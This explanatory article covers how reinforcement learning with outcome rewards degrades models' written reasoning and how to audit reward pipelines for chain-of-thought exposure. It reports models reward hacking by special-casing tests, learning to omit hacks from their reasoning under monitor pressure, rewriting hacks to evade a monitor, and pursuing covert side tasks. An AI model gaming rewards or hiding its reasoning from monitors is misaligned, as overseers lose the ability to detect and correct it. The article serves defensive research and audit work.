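# How Long Reinforcement Learning Degrades a Model's Written Reasoning, and How to Detect It

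## How reinforcement learning shapes written reasoning

A large language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer or act. This reasoning text, also called the chain of thought, helps the model with problems that take several steps. People can also inspect it. For example, someone who wants to know why a model deleted a file can read what it wrote beforehand.

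Developers strengthen this ability with reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the better-scoring attempts more likely. The score is usually an outcome reward, which depends only on the result. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a report from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a model called R1-Zero that was rewarded for correct final answers and for placing its reasoning between the right tags, but not for the content of that reasoning. During training, its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its reasoning grew longer and began to include checks and second attempts. The reasoning also became hard to read, and sometimes mixed English and Chinese in one response.

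### One training step

An agent is a model that acts in an environment over several turns. *RAGEN-2* (Wang, Gui and colleagues, 2026) breaks each turn into an observation, reasoning text, an action and a reward. The "situation" (or prompt) is everything in the model's context when it starts to reason, including earlier turns. The action may be an answer, a move in a game or a call to a tool such as a search engine. The rationale is the part of the reasoning text that gives reasons for that particular action.

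A rollout is one complete attempt, from the opening situation to the last reward. In *RAGEN*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained small agents on games such as Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. Each batch had 16 rollouts from each of 8 starting situations, and the cycle of attempting and updating ran 100 to 200 times. Researchers can compare the reasoning early and late in a run by using checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved along the way.

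The update needs a standard for "better". In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the algorithm behind R1-Zero and many later models, the standard is the group of rollouts that started from the same situation. If a group has $G$ rollouts with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, the advantage of rollout $i$ is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}.$$

Leaving aside safeguards that limit the size of a single update, training then moves the model's parameters $\theta$ in the direction

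$$\sum_{i=1}^{G} A_i \sum_{t} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_{i,t} \mid \text{everything before it}),$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that the model gives to token $y_{i,t}$, the $t$-th token of rollout $i$. The gradient is the direction that makes the token more likely, and the advantage multiplies it. As *DRACO* (2026) puts the rule, a positive advantage makes a token more likely in its context, a negative one makes it less likely, and zero leaves it alone. Only the model's own tokens should count. *Using Experience Twice* (2026), for instance, masks out the environment's observations when it computes credit for individual tokens.

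### Equal credit for every token

Suppose four rollouts on one puzzle earn rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.5. The standard deviation is also 0.5, using the formula in *Not All Tokens Deserve Equal Credit* (2026), which divides by $G$. The advantages are therefore +1, +1, −1 and −1. (Dividing by $G-1$ instead gives about ±0.87, and *OR Else* (2026) lists this convention among the things that affect the estimate.)

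The first rollout opens with "Interesting one, let me think like an engineer". Forty words later, the model works out that the left-hand box has to move first, and that step solves the puzzle. Both passages get the same multiplier, +1. Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu (2026) proved in *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* that whenever the only reward comes at the end, the advantage is the same at every position in the rollout. The algorithm credits the whole rollout and cannot divide that credit among its parts. *TACO* (2026) points out that, when a model uses tools, GRPO reinforces the code for a tool call whenever the rollout ends correctly, even if the call contributed nothing, and penalises sound early reasoning whenever a later call spoils the answer.

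The same multiplier changes some tokens' probabilities more than others, and a token that is already nearly certain hardly changes. A phrase with no bearing on success also appears in failed rollouts, where its multiplier is −1, so the increases and decreases in its probability tend to cancel over many groups. The phrase can still become more or less common by chance, because every batch is finite. It can also spread through correlation. If the rollouts that use a good strategy also tend to open with the engineer line, the line becomes more common along with the strategy.

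Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, write that outcome reward puts no optimisation pressure on the reasoning text, yet training still changes the probability of every reasoning token. Both statements are true. Two texts that lead to the same answer earn the same reward whatever they contain, so the reward doesn't favour good reasoning over bad, but the updates still change both. In supervised fine-tuning, by contrast, the model learns to reproduce written examples, and if those examples include reasoning, the loss penalises any departure from its wording.

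### When the rewards are all the same

If all four rollouts succeed, every reward is 1, which equals the mean, so every advantage is zero. (The standard deviation is also zero, so implementations add a small constant to the denominator.) The advantages are also zero if all four fail. Reward variance measures how much the rewards differ within a group, and when it is zero, the model learns nothing from the task. Mishra and colleagues note that groups with zero variance become common as a model gets better and solves most of its prompts every time.

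Dividing by the standard deviation partly hides the decline. With rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0, the one success has an advantage of about +1.73, compared with +1 for each success in the evenly split group. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes this as a bias towards questions whose results vary little. The bias disappears only when the results do not vary at all.

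The model can still change in a group with no variance, because the full objective usually has other terms. The version in *RAGEN-2* has three parts, the last two with adjustable weights $a$ and $b$:

$$\text{average advantage} \;-\; a \times \text{divergence from the reference model} \;+\; b \times \text{entropy of the output}.$$

The middle term is the KL penalty, which grows as the model's output probabilities move away from those of a reference model, typically the model as it was before this training began. The last term is the entropy bonus, which encourages varied output. These two regularisation terms don't depend on the task reward, so only they change the model in the 1, 1, 1, 1 group.

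The case for a KL penalty is mathematical. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, observe that a language model which maximises reward and nothing else ends up putting all its probability on the highest-scoring text, or on the few that tie for first place. With a penalty of strength $\beta$, the best possible model is instead

$$\pi^*(x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(x)\, e^{r(x)/\beta}.$$

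If two texts have the same reward, the exponential factor is the same for both, so their relative probabilities stay the same as in the reference model. A readable solution that was a thousand times more likely than an equally rewarded garbled one would remain so. This would strongly protect reasoning text if training reached this optimum with a fixed reference, but the constraint is looser in practice. *DeepSeek-R1* reports a KL coefficient of 0.001 and a reference model that the developers replaced with the latest version every 400 steps, so the penalty measured distance from a recent version of the model, not from a fixed one. *AgentMath* (2025) omits the penalty to encourage exploration.

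### Drift before reasoning models

Researchers saw reward training distort language well before anyone trained reasoning models this way. *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding* (Lee, Cho and Kiela, 2019) found that agents which had first learned natural language could move sharply away from it once their reward measured only success at a task. In *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language* (Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman, 2020), a speaker described one of two pictures to a listener, who had to pick the right one. A speaker that started without English and learned from reward alone invented a code. On the harder pairs, the listener trained alongside it chose correctly 98% of the time, while human listeners managed 50%, which is chance. A second speaker began with English captions. Reward training without a KL penalty reduced its messages to strings such as "it is camping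 camping", but the listener trained with it still succeeded in 82% of games.

Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues (2022), in *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models*, trained GPT-2, an early language model, to write text that a classifier would label positive. Without a KL penalty, every sample passed, but a measure of how many different words each sample contained fell from 0.86 to 0.27. With the penalty, 98% passed and the measure stayed at 0.85. Removing the penalty did not always do this much damage. When the model was trained to write negative text instead, the measure fell only to 0.83. An important difference from reasoning training is that the reward in these experiments scored the text itself, so the model could earn it by repeating a cheerful word. The picture game is a closer precedent because its reward depended only on whether the listener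 chose correctly, whatever the wording.

### From situation to reasoning to action

Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, describe a chain in which information should pass from the prompt into the reasoning text, and from the reasoning text into the answer. They also describe how a shortcut can undermine this chain by carrying information from the prompt to the answer without passing through the text. The chain can fail in four ways: the text degenerates, it stops responding to the situation, people can no longer read it, or it loses its connection to the action.

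Each of the four failures can occur without the other three, as a hypothetical agent that handles refund requests can illustrate. A customer's lamp arrived broken 12 days ago, and the shop accepts claims for 30 days. In a healthy turn, the agent would write "Broken on arrival, 12 days ago, limit is 30, so a refund is due" and then issue the refund.

In the degenerate version, the agent writes "12 days, under 30, under 30, under 30, under 30, under 30, so refund". The text is repetitive, but it contains the right number and anyone can follow it. If someone changed the 12 to 40 and the comparison to "over 30", the agent would refuse the refund. When an agent collapses into a few repeated phrasings that earned reward earlier, the failure is called the Echo Trap.

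Template collapse is reasoning that varies from sample to sample but ignores the situation. Suppose the agent writes "I should weigh the policy against the customer's experience and pick the fairest outcome, which is a refund". The prose is fluent, and a second sample would word it differently, but the agent writes something like this for every request, including one about a lamp that broke two years ago. The action still follows the text, so if "a refund" is replaced with "a refusal", the agent refuses. Two quantities from information theory distinguish template collapse from repetition. Conditional entropy is how varied the text is when the same prompt is sampled repeatedly. Mutual information, here, is how much the text reveals about which prompt produced it. In template collapse, conditional entropy stays high while mutual information is low.

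In the unreadable version, the agent writes "Marrow twelve, lantern thirty, gate soft, pour". It uses "gate hard" for late claims, and replacing "soft" with "hard" here changes its decision from a refund to a refusal. The text is specific to this customer and the agent depends on it, but nobody else can tell what it means. Language drift is movement away from ordinary human usage in words, grammar or meaning.

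The last version looks exactly like the healthy turn. The agent writes that 12 is under 30 and a refund is due, and it pays. But it pays because the customer wrote in capital letters, and it still pays when the reasoning is rewritten to argue for refusal. Reading the reasoning can't reveal this, because the text itself is correct.

### Properties that are easy to confuse

Researchers use several terms for "good" reasoning text, each with a different meaning. Legibility is whether a human or another model can understand the text. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) defines it as how well the user who wrote the prompt can follow the reasoning. This definition explicitly excludes the quality of the reasoning, so a clear argument for a wrong answer is fully legible. The paper separately scores coverage, which is whether the text contains all the reasoning needed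 for the output. A text in the wrong language can score zero on legibility and full marks on coverage, which is roughly what happens in the "marrow" turn.

An action causally depends on the reasoning text if changing the text's content changes the action. Jia and colleagues call this necessity and stress that transcripts alone cannot establish it; testing it requires altering the text. Consistency means that the action is the one the text supports, and the transcript is enough to check it. The capital-letters agent is consistent but shows no dependence. An agent that always did the opposite of what it had argued for, such as paying after arguing for refusal, would show dependence but no consistency. *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) points out that consistency alone cannot distinguish step-by-step reasoning from an explanation added afterwards.

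Faithfulness also requires the text to reflect what produced the action. One requirement in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) is completeness, meaning that the text must disclose every critical cause. An agent can pass the tests for dependence and consistency without meeting this requirement. For example, an agent might argue for treating customers generously when they shout and stingily when they don't, then do whatever it argued for. Its action depends on the text and agrees with it, but the text never mentions the shouting that decided the outcome. Text that argues for an action chosen for other reasons is rationalisation, which some papers call motivated reasoning.

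Monitorability is how well an observer can tell what a model is doing or will do from what the model shows, so it depends on both the model and the observer. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, count a behaviour as monitorable for a given class of monitors if such a monitor beats a simple baseline on cases it has not seen before. They then show how much monitorability can differ from faithfulness. In one study, models analysed code for security holes. Suppressing an internal signal linked to one step of the written reasoning changed the verdict in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 for random signals, which is modest evidence that the step mattered. Yet a jury of three language models, given the code, the reasoning and the reference answer, matched the human experts' grades on only 42% of the analyses,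 while marking every analysis "correct" would have matched 53%.

Their other study had the opposite result. A monitor correctly identified which answers had changed after the prompt cited an authority, but seven analyses of the model's internals failed to isolate a compact mechanism behind the change, and it remained unknown whether the reasoning was faithful. A rule that used only the final answers did just as well as the monitor, so the monitor's success was no evidence that the reasoning text had helped.

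## Checking whether the reward can see the reasoning

An outcome reward is supposed to depend only on the result, but a mistake in the code can make it depend on the reasoning too. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both disclosed that reasoning text had accidentally reached the reward while they were training models they later released. This check comes first because most of the later ones involve reading the reasoning, and problems are harder to spot in text that training has pushed to look good.

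### Direct pressure

A true outcome reward is a function $r(q, o)$ of the prompt $q$ and the output $o$. If the reward also depends on the reasoning text $c$, making it $r(q, c, o)$, two rollouts with the same prompt and output can earn different rewards because their reasoning differs. Training will then favour one kind of reasoning over the other, which is called direct pressure.

The reasoning can affect the reward in several ways. When no program can check a result, developers often use a grader, which is a language model that scores transcripts, or a preference model, which predicts which responses people would like better. Either one may receive the whole transcript, including the reasoning. Ordinary reward code can have the same fault. If it searches the full text for the right answer, it will reward a model for listing every candidate while it thinks. A format term, like the one that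 rewarded R1-Zero for using the right tags, has little effect on the reasoning. A length penalty that counts all tokens has more, because it lowers the reward when the model checks its answer a second time.

The most worrying case involves reward hacking, which means earning a high score in a way the developers did not intend. Suppose a coding agent writes the same program in four rollouts, and the program recognises the test inputs and returns the expected answers. In two rollouts the reasoning describes this trick, and in the other two it discusses only algorithms. If the reward depends only on whether the tests pass, all four rollouts get a reward of 1 and the model learns nothing from the task.

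If we add a grader that deducts 0.2 when the reasoning admits cheating, the rewards become 0.8, 0.8, 1 and 1. The mean is 0.9 and the standard deviation is 0.1, so the advantages are −1, −1, +1 and +1. The group contains no honest program for the update to favour, so the update mainly teaches the model to leave out the admission. If the group had included honest programs that passed the tests, the deduction would have favoured those too, which is why penalising bad thoughts looks sensible.

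The size of the deduction hardly matters here, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation. A deduction of 0.02 would give the same four advantages. A grader whose scores barely depend on the reasoning can therefore still have a strong effect in any group where the outputs otherwise score the same. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Yan and Hewitt, 2026) uses a variant that subtracts the mean without dividing, so a small deduction has only a small effect.

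Baker and colleagues found in 2025 that penalising a model for bad thoughts can lead it to hide them and keep misbehaving. Yan and Hewitt cite four later studies in which pressure from a monitor also made reasoning less informative. A test in Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), which covers its model Claude Mythos Preview, gives some idea of how much repeated feedback matters. Anthropic took transcripts of reward hacks that its training monitor reliably caught and asked the model to rewrite them to make them harder to detect. After a single attempt, the monitor still rated every hack as a severe issue. When the model had up to ten rounds, writing five variants in each and reading the monitor's reasoning between rounds, the monitor no longer rated about 40% of the hacks as severe. Anthropic considers the second condition unrealistically adversarial because it does not train against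 this monitor. That reason would not apply to a developer who included the monitor in the reward.

### Google's measurement

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026, section 3.4.5.2), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong (Cheng, 2026), compares a training run in which the reward had access to the model's thoughts with a comparable run in which it did not. The run with access was a small existing one, not part of any production model. Over that run, features of the solutions associated with reward hacking became 26% more common in relative terms, while hacking-related vocabulary became 61% less common. Silent hacks, which the reasoning did not mention, rose from 11.2% to 36.4% of all hacks. In the run without access, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant.

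During this run, the count of suspicious words fell by three-fifths while the number of hacks not mentioned in the reasoning, by a rough estimate, quadrupled. Anyone monitoring the run by that count would have concluded that the model was cheating less. The estimate assumes that the solution features track the number of hacks. If there were 100 hacks at the start, about 89 were mentioned in the reasoning and 11 were not. By the end there were 126, of which about 80 were mentioned and 46 were not.

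By this estimate, the number of mentioned hacks fell by only a tenth, far less than the vocabulary did, so unmentioned hacks don't account for most of the missing words. The model may have described the same tricks in blander terms or surrounded them with more text. The word count was therefore a poor measure even of how much the model disclosed, and it moved in the opposite direction to the amount of cheating. A better statistic is the share of hacks found by inspecting the solutions that the reasoning also mentions.

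This was one small run with one comparison. The comparison is good evidence that access to the thoughts caused the fall in mentions, but it does not show that access caused the extra hacking, since hacking can increase under any reward that has a loophole.

### The accidental exposures

Anthropic's stated practice is not to train against monitoring of the reasoning text. Its report on Mythos Preview lists two exceptions. First, filters with access to the reasoning had screened some of the fine-tuning data taken from earlier models' transcripts. Second, a technical error let reward code, and in some cases preference models, receive the reasoning in about 8% of reinforcement learning rollouts. The affected rollouts came from office work, tasks in which the model operates a graphical interface, and a small set of science and engineering environments. The same error had affected Claude Opus 4.6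 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

Anthropic does not know whether the error significantly changed the model's reasoning, but thinks it plausible that it had some effect on the model's ability to reason opaquely or keep secrets. Two of its tests are relevant but inconclusive. Mythos Preview did just as well on mathematics problems when a paraphrase replaced its reasoning, so it was probably not relying on a private code in the wording. But a paraphrase test cannot detect what the model leaves out of its reasoning, and such omissions increased in Google's run. The other test, SHADE-Arena, measures whether a model can carry out a secret side task without giving it away. In transcripts with long reasoning, the success rate rose from about 0% for previous models to about 3.8% for Mythos Preview. But Mythos Preview is also much more capable than its predecessors, and its immediate predecessor, Opus 4.6,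 had the same training error, so the comparison is weak evidence about the error's effect.

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, regards the episode mainly as a failure of process. Its *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* counts the episode as at least the second independent accident. An earlier error had exposed the reasoning in under 0.01% of samples for Opus 4.6, mostly near the end of training. The reasoning of an older model, Opus 4, had also reached the oversight signal, apparently because Anthropic had not been clear about whether it wanted to prevent this. Redwood argues that the first accident should have led to checks that would have caught the second. It estimates that noticing the problem in the 4.6 models should have taken a few person-hours, and that a process to catch most faulty environments before training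 would have taken a couple of person-weeks. These are outsiders' estimates, and Redwood calls its account of what went wrong inside the company wild speculation. It also praises Anthropic for disclosing the error and notes that the company's safety case does not rely much on readable reasoning. In the risk report, Anthropic expresses little confidence that any frontier model shows completely and accurately how it reasons.

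The same post congratulated OpenAI on apparently keeping its models' reasoning out of the reward. OpenAI later built an automated system to detect when graders see a model's reasoning, ran it on past training, and found that this had happened with several recent models. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader had scored 1.5% of rollouts. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* examines OpenAI's argument that the exposure probably did little harm.

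OpenAI had two main pieces of evidence. First, graders shown the reasoning agreed with graders not shown it about as often as two graders not shown it agreed with each other when given slightly different prompts. Second, OpenAI's measure of monitorability stayed fairly constant through the affected stages. OpenAI also repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant and found no effect on the measure, but did not repeat the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking.

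Redwood Research accepted this as moderately strong evidence against a large effect, but its main objection was about small effects. Two graders with slightly different prompts might disagree 3% of the time anyway, so nobody could detect an extra 1% of disagreement caused by the reasoning. Redwood imagined a model that mentions a desire for power in 0.1% of the affected rollouts, and a grader that marks down only those rollouts. That comes to 15 rollouts per million. (The review gives ten times that figure because of a multiplication error.) The grader comparison would miss the effect, and the monitorability score might not change, but the model could still learn to stop mentioning the desire. Training at a frontier company may be so large that even a tiny fraction of it exceeds all the reinforcement learning in most published experiments.

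OpenAI had partly anticipated this. It ran experiments that deliberately applied pressure to the reasoning, and the properties it measured did not change. All but one of these experiments had more affected samples than any of the released models. Redwood found the results convincing for the measured properties, such as how confident the reasoning sounds, but was less sure about rare admissions, which might respond to training at a different speed. Overall, Redwood judged that OpenAI's evidence had removed about 80% of the extra concern it would otherwise have had about deploying the models. It put the chance that the exposure had suppressed mentions of something like power-seeking at perhaps 3%.

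Google's result and OpenAI's are compatible. When a scorer has access to the reasoning, training can put direct pressure on that reasoning, but the amount of pressure depends on how many rollouts the scorer handles and how much its score changes with the reasoning. A developer who discovers that a scorer had this access needs to know both numbers.

### Indirect pressure

Every training update changes the reasoning as well as the output, even when the reasoning is hidden from every scorer, because the same weights produce both. Researchers disagree about what this does to the reasoning.

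The optimistic argument is that when the reward does not score the reasoning, training shapes it only by its usefulness. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) compares reasoning text to activations, the intermediate numbers inside a network. Training does not directly supervise either, but it favours whatever leads to a highly rewarded answer. The reasoning may therefore contain things the model has learned to keep out of its outputs, including an intention to misbehave. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* similarly describes the reasoning as a private space where the model learns that it can think what it likes without punishment.

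This argument holds only if the model treats its reasoning and its output separately. If training punishes outputs for mentioning a shortcut, the model might learn not to mention shortcuts in the final answer, or it might learn not to mention them at all. The more general habit would carry over into the reasoning, even though no scorer ever received the reasoning. Researchers call this spillover, and according to Redwood Research, they have already observed output training affecting the reasoning. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood suspects that spillover matters more than the accidents. In the post on Anthropic, he guesses that Claude models put noticeably less of their thinking into the reasoning text than OpenAI's models do, largely because Claude models do not sharply distinguish reasoning from output and sometimes think in the output, which graders are supposed to see.

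A model can also inherit the effects of reward pressure by training on earlier models' reasoning. Early in training, Mythos Preview learned from transcripts written by previous Claude models. Those models had learned from still older ones, and Anthropic traces the chain back to models that had some incentive to minimise harmful content in their reasoning. Discarding transcripts with alarming reasoning has a similar effect, because the next model then learns to imitate only the reassuring ones. Imitation training uses no reward, so an audit confined to reward functions would miss both effects.

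Developers can also transmit pressure from a monitor whose score never enters the reward. If they keep changing the training until the monitor's reports look good, they are selecting for models that satisfy the monitor. Anthropic acknowledges that its detection methods influence training in this way. To limit the effect, it does not use its audits and monitors for training or for developing fixes. When one reveals a problem, staff build a separate, simple evaluation that reproduces it, use that evaluation to develop a fix, and draw the training data for the fix from a third source.

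A run can produce uninformative reasoning even when the reward cannot see that reasoning. When Yan and Hewitt rewarded the wrong behaviour using outputs alone, a monitor reading the reasoning flagged only 18% of the resulting hacks on average. The reasoning tended either to keep discussing the task as stated or to collapse, while the output violated the task's intent.

### Auditing the reward path

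An audit begins with a list of everything that contributes to the reward: test programs, graders, preference models, format checks, length terms and penalties from monitors. For each one, the developer should log the exact input it received after all templates and truncation, the score it returned, the environment and the stage of training. The developer should check the logged inputs rather than rely on the intended design, because training departed from that design in the accidents at Anthropic and OpenAI. For fine-tuning data, the developer should separately record which model wrote the reasoning, which filters screened the data, and whether those filters had access to the reasoning.

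The next step is to mask the reasoning. An agent's history may contain reasoning from earlier turns, so the mask has to cover every turn. Applying it in one shared place, before any environment's reward code runs, is safer. Redwood Research guesses that Anthropic's error arose because many groups were building environments in parallel, any of which could expose the reasoning, and nobody was responsible for checking them all. A format check can run separately and pass on only a yes or no. A length term can count only output tokens. Limiting the length of the reasoning is direct pressure, so a developer who wants to do it should record it as a deliberate choice.

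Monitors can still read everything, as long as their verdicts go to people and not into the reward. The reward can then no longer penalize a hack that only the reasoning reveals, so the developer has to close the loophole in the environment instead. A mask also can't remove reasoning that the model writes in its output, so someone should read a sample of outputs to see how common this is.

The simplest way to test the mask is to read what the scorers received. Redwood Research suggests inspecting 100 random inputs. If a fraction $p$ of inputs contains reasoning, the chance that none of the 100 does is $(1-p)^{100}$. At 8% exposure, that is about 1 in 4,000, so the inspection would almost certainly have caught Anthropic's larger error. At OpenAI's 1.5%, it would miss the problem 22% of the time. At 0.01%, the upper limit for the earlier Opus 4.6 error, it would miss the error 99% of the time,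 and the developer would need about 30,000 inputs for a 95% chance of catching it. Sampling by environment is much more efficient. If a fault exposes every rollout in one environment, a single input from that environment reveals it, however small the environment's share of the whole run. The developer should repeat the sampling at each stage, because the earlier Opus 4.6 error was concentrated near the end.

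Software can check far more inputs than people can read. One method is to put a random string in the reasoning of some test rollouts and search the scorer's logged inputs for it. This detects reasoning that reaches the scorer even if it doesn't affect the score, but it fails if the scorer receives a summary of the reasoning instead of the text.

Redwood Research proposes a test that also covers this case. The developer changes the reasoning, leaves the rest of the rollout alone, and checks whether the reward changes. If the scorer is deterministic, any change in the reward proves that the reasoning affects it. If the scores vary slightly each time, the developer has to score both versions repeatedly and compare the gap between them with the ordinary variation.

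Replacing the reasoning with blank text, or with reasoning from a different rollout, tests whether the reward is sensitive to the reasoning in general. Both tests could miss a grader that reacts only to an admission of cheating or a stated wish for power, as in Redwood's hypothetical case. Such statements may be too rare to appear in a random sample, so the developer should insert them deliberately. It is also worth switching the mask off in one test environment to confirm that the checks raise an alarm. If they don't, the lack of an alarm elsewhere is not evidence that the mask works.

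If the audit finds that the reasoning was exposed to the reward in a completed run, the developer can rescore the logged rollouts with and without the reasoning. Redwood Research recommends dividing the average difference by the standard deviation of the reward during training, which shows how large the reasoning's effect was relative to the overall variation in reward. In a system that uses GRPO, the developer should also make this comparison within groups, because a difference that looks negligible across the whole run can determine the advantages when outputs in a group score equally. The most informative follow-up is to repeat the affected stage with the reasoning properly masked and compare the share of silent hacks in the two models.

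## Spotting repetition and shrinking reasoning

Simple counts can reveal some kinds of damage to reasoning text, such as when it gets shorter, repeats itself, or uses the same wording in every rollout. A program can track these changes with very little compute, so it makes sense to do this before any check that requires careful reading. The counts are hard to interpret, though, because they also change when training is going well.

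### The Echo Trap

In *RAGEN*, Wang and colleagues trained agents on four tasks, starting from open Qwen2.5 models. A model with 0.5 billion parameters learned three small games, and one with 3 billion learned WebShop, a simulated online shop where the agent must find and buy a product that matches a request. In the game Bandit, the agent picks one of two options with suggestive names, such as Dragon and Phoenix. Phoenix always pays 0.15. Dragon pays 1 a quarter of the time and nothing otherwise, so it pays more on average. In Sokoban, the agent pushes a box to a target and cannot pull it back after a bad push. In Frozen Lake, the agent crosses an icy grid with holes in it and slips sideways on two moves out of three.

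Each rollout could last up to 5 turns and 10 actions. Training ran for 200 updates, or 100 in WebShop. The reward came from the task, apart from a 0.1 penalty for omitting the required tags, so it did not score the content of the reasoning. The researchers tried both GRPO and Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an older algorithm in which a second network, the critic, estimates how much reward to expect from each point in the text.

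The Bandit and Sokoban agents improved at first and then collapsed. PPO delayed the collapse in these games, but GRPO was more stable than PPO in Frozen Lake. The WebShop agents kept improving, probably because the model could already handle shopping language and earned high rewards from the start.

The reasoning in Bandit changed a great deal. Before training, one rollout described Dragon as "associated with patience, strength, and reliability", while another argued that Phoenix was "more likely to give higher rewards on average". After 150 updates, a typical rollout read "My initial intention is to pick arm Dragon", followed by a sentence saying that the agent would now go for Dragon. Another joined the same two sentences with "so". A third mentioned an analysis of both options but did not include one.

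This is the Echo Trap. Wang and colleagues suggest that training over-amplifies shortcuts the model already had and discourages it from trying others. In these late rollouts the model still chose Dragon, the better option, but the reasons had disappeared from the text. A developer who watched only the success rate would have seen no sign of a problem.

### Warning signs before a collapse

The researchers also looked for statistics that changed before performance did. The most useful was the standard deviation of rewards among rollouts from the same situation. In Frozen Lake with PPO, it dropped sharply at update 40, and the mean reward collapsed at update 90. In Bandit with PPO, it was lowest at around update 70, about 50 updates before the mean reward peaked. But in Sokoban with PPO, the standard deviation and the mean fell together near update 10, so there was no warning.

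The size of the gradient spiked later, at about update 170 in Bandit, 110 in Sokoban and 90 in Frozen Lake. After a spike, even a small update could change the model drastically, and recovery was unlikely. A spike therefore comes too late to serve as a warning, but it is a reason to go back to an earlier checkpoint.

Entropy, which measures how varied the model's output is, changed less predictably. It declined steadily in the healthiest run, Frozen Lake with GRPO, but rose quickly or moved erratically as the reasoning collapsed in Bandit and Sokoban with GRPO. An alarm set only for falling entropy, the change one might expect from repetitive text, would have missed both collapses.

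None of these statistics measures the reasoning text. The spread of rewards also falls when an agent masters its task, and in Frozen Lake, performance was close to its best when the spread dropped. Still, the spread seems to matter, since training only on the situations with the most varied rewards delayed or prevented the collapse. A developer who sees the spread fall should read some rollouts before deciding that anything is wrong. The update numbers come from small models playing simple games, so there is no reason to expect the same timing elsewhere.

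### When the reasoning shrinks

The reasoning in *RAGEN* also got much shorter. The table gives its average length in tokens, and the last column gives the same count for agents the researchers trained without asking for reasoning.

| Task | Before training | Update 100 | Update 200 | Trained without reasoning, update 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bandit | 66 | 26 | 18 | 12 |
| Bandit with reversed payoffs | 69 | 34 | 31 | 13 |
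| Sokoban | 307 | 105 | 90 | 60 |

By the end of training, the Bandit agent was writing only about 5 tokens more than an agent that had never been asked to reason. When reasoning shrinks this much, the model may have learned the task so well that it no longer needs to write anything down. Or it may have lost the ability to reason in writing, in which case it will fail on problems that require it.

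Wang and colleagues compared the accuracy of agents trained with and without reasoning, using a stabilised version of their method. In Bandit, they trained the agents with the names Teacher and Engineer and tested them with Librarian and Trader. The agent with reasoning chose correctly every time, and the agent without it 81% of the time. When the payoffs contradicted what the names suggested, accuracy was 68% with reasoning and 56% without. In Sokoban, the agent with reasoning solved 21.5% of the puzzles and the agent without it 20.7%, a difference of about two puzzles in the test set of 256. On a version of Sokoban with unfamiliar symbols, the agent without reasoning did better, solving 26% compared with 19%.

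So training with reasoning was worthwhile in Bandit, even though the text shrank by almost three-quarters, but it made little difference in Sokoban. These results compare two ways of training an agent and don't show whether the finished agent still uses the few words it writes.

The Sokoban agent had not mastered its task, since it was still failing about four puzzles in five. The game doesn't seem to require written reasoning, because a model that the researchers trained to imitate solutions containing only the moves solved 74.6% of the puzzles. They suspect that the agent's reasoning faded because the reward came late and was the same for a sensible plan as for lucky trial and error. In one rollout, the agent wrote that it needed to push the target, which is impossible in this game, but two turns later the box was in place and the agent received its reward.

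Harder problems can help separate the two explanations. A model that has only become more concise should still write more when a problem requires it. There is a hint of this in the table, where the reasoning stayed longer in the version of Bandit with misleading names. If a late checkpoint stays brief on hard problems and also solves fewer of them than an early checkpoint did, training has probably removed something useful. This test only works if the early checkpoint can solve some of the problems. A larger version of Sokoban would not have worked, because agents with and without reasoning both solved under 3% of it.

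The average length can also hide differences between rollouts. An average of 90 tokens could mean that every rollout has 90, or that half have 180 and the rest are empty. It is better to plot the whole distribution and count the empty reasoning blocks separately.

Reasoning can lose variety without getting shorter. In *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary*, Maniparambil, Karuvally and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on logic puzzles and tested it on hard mathematics. They used a classifier to sort passages of reasoning into nine kinds, such as computing, checking and backtracking. During the reinforcement learning stage, the number of computing passages per solution rose from 4.6 to 8.1, and unbroken runs of setting up, computing and checking doubled in length. Passages that proposed a tentative idea fell by 70%, and those that abandoned an approach fell by 80%.

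The share of problems that the model solved at least once in 32 attempts also rose, from 23% to 29%. But a variant of the training that preserved the tentative ideas and the backtracking reached 36%, which suggests that the original training had removed something useful, a loss that reasoning length and accuracy alone would not have revealed.

### When repetition makes it longer

Training can also make reasoning longer. Yeo, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, trained two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and no term for length. The reasoning still grew until it reached the limit of about 16,000 tokens. Accuracy then fell, at times to nearly zero, because so many responses were cut off before giving an answer.

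To control the growth, the researchers made the reward depend on length. Correct answers scored higher when they were short, while wrong answers lost fewer points when they were long, to encourage the model to think for longer about problems it couldn't yet solve. In one configuration, a correct answer scored between 2 (very short) and 1 (close to the limit). A wrong answer scored between −10 (very short) and 0 (close to the limit), with −5 at half the maximum length. Any response that hit the limit scored −10.

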